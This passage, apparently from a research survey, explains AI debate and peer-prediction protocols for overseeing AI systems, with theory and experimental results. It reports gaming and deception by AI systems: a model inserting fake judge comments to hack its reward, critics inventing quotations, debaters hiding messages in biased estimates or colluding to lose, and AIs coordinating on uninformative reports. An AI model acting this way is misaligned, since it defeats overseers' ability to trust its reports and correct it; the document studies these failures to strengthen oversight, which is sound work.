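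The converse also holds. A judge who reads a·log₂(n) bits can read from at most nᵃ different positions, counting every possible value of those bits. The debaters can omit any round the judge would never read, so the debate doesn't have to be long. The questions a judge can decide by reading only O(log n) bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows some extra precomputed information for each input size.

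No judge can do much better. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the judge must read each of them in some debate. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two next places, so ℓ reads allow at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^ℓ − 1 places in total, and ℓ must be at least log₂(n). For an input of a million bits, that is 20 reads. A judge who chooses places at random and may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs at least log₂(n) − 3 reads.

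By the paper's own formula, a procedure with n³ gates would take about 63 reads on a million-bit input, so it is somewhat too strong to conclude, as the paper does, that such an input needs only about 20 reads however complex the problem is. Still, 63 bits is very little to read, and the true requirement might be lower. Nobody is likely to settle this soon, because proving that some efficiently solvable problem needs even log₂(n) + 6 reads would show that it requires at least 8n gates, and the best comparable result so far is about 5n.

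### What the bound takes for granted

The theorem guarantees that the honest debater has a winning strategy, but the debater may need unlimited computing power to find it. This matters little for an explicit circuit, because Alice and Bob can both run the circuit, and Bob finds Alice's error by comparing her values with his own. But for the hardest problems in PSPACE, no realistic AI could work out what to say.

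The judge must also be exact. In the example with 2²⁰ gates, the verdict depends on a single check, and a dishonest Alice can choose where to put her mistake. A judge who would assess 99.99% of the gates correctly would still be wrong about 105 or so of them, and Alice needs only one. Repeating the debate doesn't help if the judge makes the same error each time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges, such as language models, among their open problems.

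Counting bits also understates the work of a human judge. A judge can quickly check a claim that a gate has inputs 1 and 0 and output 1, but only because everyone already knows what the gate should do. A step in a real argument might be "this measurement rules out contamination", and the judge may need an hour of background reading to assess it.

Many tasks have no circuit. People can check whether a program returns the right value, but they have no agreed procedure for deciding whether its design will be easy to maintain. The debaters could break that question into smaller ones, but the judge would also have to agree that their answers settle the original one.

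Finally, the debate works only if Bob tries to win. If he and Alice are copies of the same model and both prefer a false answer, he can lose on purpose by pointing to a correct gate.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Even an honest Bob who wants to win may know that an argument is flawed without being able to say where the flaw is. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had arisen unprompted in debate experiments.

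Her example uses a large number x that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but no known method can find the factors in reasonable time. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which. If he picks a range, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones, and so on. By the end, Bob has almost certainly followed a branch where all of Alice's statements are true.

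Changing the rule for who wins such debates doesn't solve the problem. If Alice wins whenever Bob fails to find an error, she can defend a falsehood by making her argument too complicated for him to find the flaw. If Bob can win just by saying that an error must exist somewhere, he can defeat any long argument, even a sound one.

In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a protocol that avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps a person could judge. For a large program, she would need to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. Debate then loses most of its appeal, because the debaters can no longer expand only the part in dispute.

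#### Making the claimant find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the difficult job to Alice instead. In the protocol, which they first released in June 2025, Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. Bob starts by giving a probability that Alice's claim is true. Each round then has four steps:

- Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
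- Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
- The protocol works out what these imply for the original claim. If they differ from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses.
- Alice chooses a subclaim, and the next round is about that.

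In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new figures. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so one late success can outweigh all of Alice's earlier losses.

Suppose Alice's claim is true, but Bob gives it a probability of only 20% and Alice objects that this is too low. If Bob then gives honest probabilities for the subclaims, they might imply a probability of 90% for the original claim, and Alice gains from the inconsistency. If he keeps lying, he must underrate at least one true subclaim. Alice pursues that subclaim until Bob contradicts himself or the human judge contradicts him.

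Now suppose the claim is false and Alice has hidden the error in one of ten subclaims, without knowing which. Bob says that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true, but that exactly one is false, so the whole claim has no chance of being true. Alice can't gain from this, because whichever subclaim she picks is true nine times out of ten, as Bob said. Bob only needs to be suitably uncertain about where the error is, and no longer has to find it.

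#### When a sound argument loses

Bob can use the same tactic against a correct proof. Suppose Alice's proof has 100 steps. Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being right but says that exactly one is wrong, so he rejects the proof. Each of his estimates is off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains little by disputing any one of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest Alice can win, but only when her argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a small probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. The proof has ρ = 100, because any one error makes the conclusion wrong and the errors might never occur together. An argument that rests on many independent pieces of evidence can be much more stable. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the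 conclusion follows the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies must be wrong to reverse it, so ρ is 4.

Alice needs just one stable way to break down her claim, and she must be able to answer all its subclaims. Without one, she loses even when she is right, but an honest Bob can still defeat false claims on average. Erring toward rejection seems right for approving dangerous actions. It is less suitable for deciding whether a system is dangerous, since a correct but fragile warning would also be rejected. For mathematics, where arguments are usually fragile, the researchers suggest having software check formal proofs and using debate for the rest.

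The guarantee has other limits. The computation Bob needs is comparable to Alice's only when each claim has few subclaims, because part of the bound grows like q·2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims. Going from two subclaims to ten multiplies this factor by about 84 million. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers at every step, so training would have to find the strategy in some other way. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the error.

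### Random checks, if the argument is robust

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again divides her claim into subclaims, but this time she also says which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round. The human judge decides only the final subclaim.

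Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and claims that 66 do. If the assumption lacks majority support, at most 49 papers support it, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and have at least a 26% chance of choosing a lie. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single lie could have changed the result, and Bob's chance would have been as low as 2%. The protocol lets him reject such an argument outright.

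For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each subclaim a weight and samples in proportion to the weights. He makes the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. That smallest sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it is equivalent to the stability ρ above. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. Sampling this way, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ.

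The chance of tracing the lie through all d rounds is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would catch a false claim with 95% probability. Each debate uses one human judgement, while checking everything could take 99³, or nearly a million.

Random spot checks often miss rare errors, but under these rules Alice must make arguments in which rare errors can't change the answer. Hiding a single flaw no longer helps her, because a false conclusion requires many.

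The protocol of Li and colleagues also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, which works on average over many questions and in which Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. The new protocol's guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The researchers expect this to make training more stable.

The number of human judgements needed provably can't fall much further. Suppose every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least 4, there are three levels, and each final subclaim needs a different human judgement. Then Bob and the judge together need at least 58 judgements to be right 95% of the time, even if Bob is honest. The circuit of a million gates needed only 23 bits because Bob could find the faulty gate himself. Here he has to search, because he can learn the truth only by asking for human judgements.

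The lower bound assumes that human judgement is a black box, which debaters can query but not analyse. Much more powerful protocols exist for cases where the judge's procedure can be examined, but Li and colleagues doubt that they would carry over to people. Debaters who could predict the judge might need fewer queries, but they could also use their predictions to find the judge's blind spots.

### True arguments with a second purpose

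All these protocols aim at a correct verdict, but an AI that argues honestly for that verdict can still choose which arguments to make. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. She wins and the verdict is correct, but the judge also forms a view about who is to blame, which Bob had no reason to contest.

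When several answers are correct, a debater can also hide a message in its choice of answer. Suppose Alice has to find one faulty line of code, and both halves of the program contain several. Any of them is a correct answer, so she can send one bit by choosing which half to pick from. Over 100 such choices, she could send 100 bits to the judge or anyone else who reads the transcript.

Holland and colleagues measure this in a debate about a computation with random steps. In each round, Alice estimates the probability that the next bit is 1, and Bob can challenge estimates that are too far off. Alice secretly raises all her estimates by a small amount Δ to signal one answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question, or lowers them to signal the other. If Δ is small enough, her chance of winning barely changes. But the signal accumulates, and it takes on the order of 1/Δ² rounds for the transcript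 to reveal a substantial part of the answer.

The numbers in this example are less alarming than the general point. Even in the most favourable case the theorem covers, the guarantee that Alice keeps winning requires Δ to stay below about 0.0004. At that size, 1/Δ² is nearly six million rounds for a single bit. Choosing among true arguments, as in the bridge example, looks like a much easier way to influence a judge.

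A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge the average of Alice's estimates over the last W rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out over many rounds while a constant shift doesn't, so the smallest shift he can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√W. With 100 rounds instead of one, he can detect a shift about a tenth as large. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who shifts her estimates by more than the new limit wins less than 1% of the time. But the judge has to do more work to settle these challenges, and the guarantee covers only a constant shift. Alice could alternate between raising and lowering her estimates in a pattern that her intended reader knows, and the average would look normal.

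## Experiments with judges who see only part of the material

In theory, a judge can settle a debate by reading a few dozen bits, as long as the debaters play perfectly and the judge makes no mistakes. Real judges read hundreds of words and often make mistakes. To find out whether debate helps them, researchers ask questions with known answers, withhold part of the material from the judge, and count how often the judge is right.

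Most of the early experiments use QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mainly science-fiction stories. The judge chooses between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Some judges get no help. In consultancy, the judge hears from a single adviser who has read the story. Researchers usually make this adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge when. In debate, two advisers who have read the story argue for opposite answers.

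The advisers can usually quote the story, and software marks the quotations that match it word for word, so the judge can be sure that a marked quotation comes from the story. Limits on words, quotations or turns stop the advisers from giving the judge the whole text.

### Reading tests from 2022 to 2024

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds with a story, too little time to read it through. Professional writers, standing in for AIs, had written an argument for each answer and picked up to three quotations to support it. On the largest group of questions, judges were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% when they also saw the quotations, and 72% when they saw the arguments as well. The quotations helped, probably by showing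 judges where to look, but the arguments added nothing. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, although arguments for correct answers were no longer than those for wrong ones.

These arguments didn't respond to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals. Its sixteen judges, who had done well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. They were right 74.8% of the time when they had the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and rebuttals. The difference was not statistically significant.

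Debate did better when the judge couldn't open the story at all. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, so each round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story. Judges were right 84% of the time with two debaters and 74% with one consultant. The debates were also 68% as long as the consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text.

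These judges had a reason to be brief, because their score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability they finally assigned to the correct answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. If a judge currently assigns 80% probability to the correct answer, another round improves the score only if it raises that probability to about 83%.

Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers. A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported clear gains from AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that predicted the judge's preferences picked the most persuasive. Each transcript had three rounds and at most 900 words. In 953 test judgements, people were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with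 consultancy, compared with 60% unaided. Language models were less accurate judges, but debate also raised their accuracy by 28 points.

| Experiment | What the judge could read of the story | No adviser | One adviser | Two opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | All of it, for 90 seconds | 68% (73% with quotations) | Not tested | 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | 74.8% (with quotations) | Not tested | 72.2% |
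| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | Quotations only | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | Quotations only | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The difference between the earlier and later results is probably due in large part to how much of the story the judge could see. In the 2022 experiments, judges could search the story themselves, so reading the arguments took time away from a better source. In the later ones, judges learned about the story only from the advisers, and an opponent could supply a passage that a dishonest adviser had left out. Debate may therefore have helped in these later experiments largely by finding evidence. That is useful to an overseer who can't read a long log, but less useful to one who can read an AI's whole answer and still can't tell whether it is right.

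### When the judge can see the whole task

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this second situation by adding tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. On tasks where nothing was hidden, however, the judges lacked ability, which quotations can't supply, and debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

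A consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time is also a weak baseline for debate. An ordinary assistant might be right 80% of the time, and a judge who always agreed with it would then be right just as often. *Confirmation bias* (2025) says such consultancies can induce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) avoids the comparison with consultancy. It runs each procedure once with an AI that argues for the truth and once with an AI that argues for a falsehood, and calculates how much better the truthful AI scores.

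Part of debate's advantage comes from hearing both sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges answered 73.5% of the easier reading questions correctly with one consultant, 82.2% with two consultants who argued for opposite answers but never responded to each other, and 82.5% with a debate. On harder questions, accuracy was 56.7% with one consultant, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with a debate, so the exchange itself may have helped more there.

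In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with a stronger baseline, in which one model proposed the answer it thought best and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic then said whether it agreed and why. The judge saw the full problem and the proposed answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, and the researchers tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge.

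Adding the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and had no effect in the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by always approving. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked much less for itself after the critic had spoken, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on debate, an overseer could test whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

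#### Judges with opinions of their own

Real overseers often have an opinion before they hear any argument. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and were 4–10% more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Debate helped judges with mainstream beliefs the most, but it also moved sceptics towards accurate views.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose less familiar subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of their 507 human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over three turns of at most 100 words each. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but barely changed after consultancy, going from 51.3% to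 48.8%.

The rise was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was not impressive. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 92 judges, so its true accuracy could be between roughly 47% and 68%. Some of the rise may also be a return towards 50% after a low start by chance. These debaters had no hidden text to quote, so their judges had less evidence to use than Khan and colleagues' judges did.

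Language models gave mixed results as judges. With no implanted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, but Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An overseer who wants to replace human judges with a cheap model can't assume that results with people will hold for the model.

### Training with debate

Most of the AI advisers in these experiments had no special training in debate, although debate was originally proposed as a training method, in which a model adapts to whatever wins the judge's approval. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained models this way, but only to defend answers assigned to them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether debate training also improves the answers a model works out for itself. RLAIF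 is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another.

The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept unchanged. It read the question and the model's written solution, but not the model's private reasoning, and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model that wrote the solution also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. The critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

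Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer, and the model stayed close to its best accuracy.

That best accuracy was 74.7% on new problems, compared with 72.6% without a critic. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of about two percentage points is small. The stability matters more, because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because half of each training batch went to the critic.

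In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It had trouble persuading a judge who was stubborn or inconsistent.

The positive results may also depend on the setting. Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. Accuracy also rose in that work, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms. All of these experiments used problems with definite answers. A weak judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one when correctness is partly a matter of judgement.

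### How many turns, and how long?

Extra rounds of debate have mostly added little. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and saw no measurable change, so most of the benefit came from a single critique. Khan and colleagues let human judges ask questions after each round, but accuracy stayed the same. This surprised the researchers, because questions should let judges direct the debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

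Letting the solver reply to the critic helped a very weak judge but not the normal one. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. With the reply, this judge's verdicts became more reliable, and training reached nearly the same accuracy as with the normal judge and no reply.

In the theory, each round of debate narrows the dispute. In these experiments, the debaters argued freely and the judge read all their arguments, so a second round mainly gave the judge more to read. The results therefore don't show that long debates are pointless.

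Message length mattered more than the number of turns. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error in full. Restricting length therefore reduced both manipulation and the information the judge received, much as Christiano expected when he proposed low-bandwidth oversight.

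Even with a word limit, critics exploited the judge's limited access to the material. When the solver gave no reply, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Software that verified quotations, as in the reading experiments, would have exposed some of these false claims.

### Do the results survive stronger persuaders?

A more persuasive adviser can make consultancy worse. Suppose a consultant persuades the judge 90% of the time when it argues for the correct answer and 60% of the time when it argues for the wrong one. If the two cases are equally common, the judge is right 65% of the time. If the consultant improves until those rates are 98% and 90%, the judge is right only 54% of the time. Khan and colleagues saw this pattern when they selected more persuasive arguments. Consultants became relatively better at defending wrong answers,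 and judges became less accurate.

AI systems are already very persuasive when no opponent argues against them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them with people in 18,978 text conversations. On policy questions, AI moved participants 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In another experiment, AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, while professional canvassers raised donations by 7 pence.

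The AI's advantage on policy questions seems to come from how much information it gives. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Listeners were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of its claims were false.

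Opinions on policy don't have correct answers, so these experiments measured how far people's views shifted, not how often they were wrong. Nobody argued against the AI. But an overseer who relies on one AI's account is in much the same position as these listeners. A word limit would reduce the AI's influence without making its claims more accurate. Most of the effect on attitudes had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but this doesn't help an overseer who has to decide straight away.

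When both sides of a debate become more persuasive, the judge's accuracy depends on how much easier it is to defend the truth than a falsehood. Khan and colleagues found that greater persuasive skill helped debaters more when they argued for the correct answer, and that judges became more accurate as debaters improved. Michael and colleagues' comparison of human debaters with GPT-4 suggests the same.

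Other evidence suggests that truth's advantage could shrink. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true and false claims were equally persuasive when the listener was unsure, and that false claims were less persuasive only when the listener was already confident of the truth. Truth therefore seems to help least when an overseer is unsure, which is when they are most likely to consult an AI. The paper also found that truth gave language models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders, perhaps because the models were more persuasive in general.

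Khan and colleagues also got their encouraging results under favourable conditions. Their judges could rely on verified quotations from a short story, and the debaters became more persuasive only through selection among drafts, a much milder pressure than training. When Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters, debate worked only with tight word limits. It seems reasonable to expect debate to keep working when debaters are more persuasive if messages are short and the judge can check the important evidence, but there is little reason yet to expect this of long debates about claims that nobody can verify.

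### Accuracy per minute of the judge's time

An overseer with limited time needs to know how much each minute of judging improves accuracy, and few of these experiments measure it. Khan and colleagues' judges read at most 900 words from the advisers instead of a story of about 5,000 words, and were right 88% of the time. People who read whole stories were right 89% of the time, though the researchers think such readers would do better on the questions they selected. The study collected 6,476 human judgements and used more than a thousand hours of annotators' time, which is at least nine minutes per judgement. Reading a whole story takes 20 minutes at 250 words a minute. On these rough figures, debate reduced the judge's reading by about four-fifths and the time spent by about half.

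The first experiment by Parrish and colleagues is unusual in reporting how long judges took. The median judge took 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 seconds with quotations, and 57 seconds with quotations and arguments. Quotations made judges faster and more accurate. In a pilot, changing the time limit between 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference to accuracy.

Several quick judgements might be better than one careful debate, but the benefit depends on how independent the judges' mistakes are. If five people each spent a minute with a story and its quotations, and each was right 73% of the time with independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 87% of the time and take five minutes in total. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, because the same misleading quotation can fool all of them. When Carro and colleagues combined their judges' verdicts after a debate, simple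 voting was right 62.5% of the time, hardly better than the 61.3% for individual judges.

An overseer can also use a judge's confidence to decide where to spend more time. In Khan and colleagues' non-interactive debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of cases, and were right in 94% of those. An overseer could accept these verdicts and spend the time saved on the rest. To find out whether this beats simpler methods, researchers would have to give every method the same total time, including the time judges spend checking quotations and asking questions. They would also need to include a judge who spends all that time searching the original material without an adviser.

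## Comparing the reports of several AIs

In a debate, the judge must be able to settle at least the last point in dispute, but an overseer who can't check any part of a claim can still ask several AIs the same question and compare their answers. Rewarding the AIs only for agreeing doesn't work well, because an AI that has noticed something unusual expects the others to have missed it, and so expects a higher reward for not reporting it.

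Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a better rule called peer prediction, which rewards each reviewer according to how well their report predicts another reviewer's. They intended it for people who rate products or review academic papers, where there is often no objective outcome to check the ratings against.

### Scoring one report against another

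In an example with numbers from Miller and colleagues, two AIs, Alice and Bob, both review a program that is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound program makes a good impression on a reviewer 85% of the time, and a flawed one 45% of the time. Given the program's quality, Alice's and Bob's impressions are independent. Each reports "good" or "bad".

Before hearing from Alice, the overseer expects Bob to say "good" with probability 65%. If Alice says "good", the overseer raises this to 71%, and if she says "bad", it lowers it to 54%. Alice's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that her report implied for what Bob actually said. For example, if both say "bad", she scores ln(0.46), or −0.77. Scores closer to zero are better. If Bob is honest, Alice can expect these scores:

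| Alice's impression | Expected score if she says "good" | Expected score if she says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Bad | −0.76 | −0.69 |

Honesty is best in both rows. A reward for agreement would encourage Alice to lie in the second row, because even after a bad impression, she thinks Bob will probably say "good". The logarithmic score avoids this because its average is highest when the overseer uses the probabilities Alice believes, and an honest report leads the overseer to those probabilities.

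Alice gains only about 0.07 by honestly reporting a bad impression. If she wants the program approved, and a false "good" would get her something worth 1, the overseer must multiply all the scores by about 15 to keep her honest.

The overseer must also know how often sound programs and flawed programs each make a good impression. The method in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) avoids this requirement by also asking respondents to predict how others will answer. It gives high scores to answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 25% of reviewers report a flaw but the group's average prediction was 10%, reporting a flaw earns a high score even though most reviewers disagree.

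### Equilibria without information

Honesty is an equilibrium in this example, but so is giving the same report regardless of the program. If Alice and Bob always say "good", each scores −0.34, and either would drop to −0.62 by switching to "bad" alone. If they always say "bad", each scores −0.77, and either would drop to −1.24 by switching to "good" alone. Honest reporting scores −0.63 on average, so the AIs score highest by always saying "good".

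A small change to the score can remove this advantage. The overseer subtracts the logarithm of the probability it gave Bob's report before it heard from Alice, so her score measures only how much her report improves the prediction. If the overseer realises that both AIs always say "good", it predicts Bob's report perfectly with or without Alice's, and she scores zero, compared with an average of 0.015 for honest reporting.

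But the overseer has to realise what the AIs are doing. If it still assumed they were honest, always saying "good" would earn each AI 0.09, six times as much as honesty. If both AIs swap the two words, their reports predict each other as well as honest ones do, so an overseer that adjusts to the swap rewards them the same as for honesty.

### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts this method to evaluate and train language models. Several participants answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert, predicts one participant's answer with and without seeing another's. The second participant's score is how much seeing its answer raises the log-probability that the expert assigns to the first participant's exact text. The expert also sees both participants' answers to a few earlier questions, which helps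 it learn how they usually respond. The procedure repeats this for every pair and never uses the correct answer.

In the training experiment, the researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B to deceive by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This second round of training recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model. Training on an ordinary judge's ratings did worse, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

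Peer prediction also distinguished honest from deceptive participants better than an ordinary judge did when the evaluator was much weaker than the participants. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with experts more than 100 times smaller than the participants. Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable expert can often predict an answer by solving the problem itself, so it gains little from another participant's answer. A weak expert depends on that answer, so it gains more from an honest answer and loses more from a deceptive one.

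The pattern has exceptions. Experts with 360 million and 1.5 billion parameters scored the honest version of Qwen2.5-7B above the deceptive version on 78.5% and 76.9% of questions, respectively, but a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44.3%, worse than chance. An overseer would therefore have to test several experts on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

A high score is also weaker evidence of correctness than of honesty. In one comparison, scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert correlated at 0.19 with whether individual answers were right, and scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert correlated at −0.16. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to grade the answers directly gave a correlation of 0.24. When the researchers averaged over subjects, peer prediction scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities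 (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56).

The theory behind the method assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ, as long as there are many participants and experts whose beliefs are representative. If the two quantities that measure variation in beliefs add up to 1, their formula requires about 720 participants and 720 experts to guarantee, with 95% probability, that a model choosing among four answers can't gain more than 0.1 by lying. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its success doesn't follow from the theorem and is evidence about these particular models.

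### Using what AIs believe about one another

Bergemann and colleagues use peer scores to control what AIs do as well as what they report. Suppose a patch has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, Alice and Bob both find nothing wrong. If it is unsafe, exactly one of them finds the flaw, and each is equally likely to find it. Both want to deploy the patch whether or not it is safe.

An AI that found the flaw knows that the other found nothing. An AI that found nothing thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other found nothing either. The overseer can use this difference in beliefs to set the following scores:

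| Alice's report | Score if Bob reports no flaw | Score if Bob reports a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Flaw | 1 | −1 |

If Alice found the flaw and Bob is honest, she gets 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. If she found nothing, she expects 5/9 from saying so and 1/3 from inventing a flaw. The overseer also subtracts whatever Alice gains from deployment, and imposes an unlimited penalty if she departs from the agreed action. Both AIs then report honestly and deploy only safe patches.

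Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works for any rule the AIs are able to follow, provided that each possible type of AI has different beliefs about the others and that rewards have no limit. They offer the result as a benchmark, and both conditions are demanding. An AI with a dangerous aim might have the same beliefs about other AIs as a harmless one, and then the scores couldn't distinguish them. If their beliefs differ only slightly, the rewards must be very large. Suppose one type thinks another AI has a 50% chance of being honest, and a second type thinks the chance is 51%. A false report then lowers an AI's expected score by only 0.0002, so offsetting a gain of 1 from lying requires multiplying the scores by 5,000.

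The overseer must also know what each type believes and wants, whereas Qiu and colleagues leave the predictions to the expert. The scheme can have bad equilibria. In the patch example, Alice could always report a flaw and Bob could never report one, whatever they find. Neither would gain by changing strategy alone, and the overseer would never deploy anything.

### Letting disagreement reveal bias

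Another of Bergemann and colleagues' schemes makes each AI's reward depend on how far its action is from the other's. Losses are quadratic, as in the running example, but here two AIs each know θ and take an action themselves. The overseer wants both actions to equal θ and doesn't know the AIs' biases, b₁ and b₂.

The easiest case is when the biases are always equal and opposite. The overseer chooses a small number η and fines each AI

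(1/η − 1)/2

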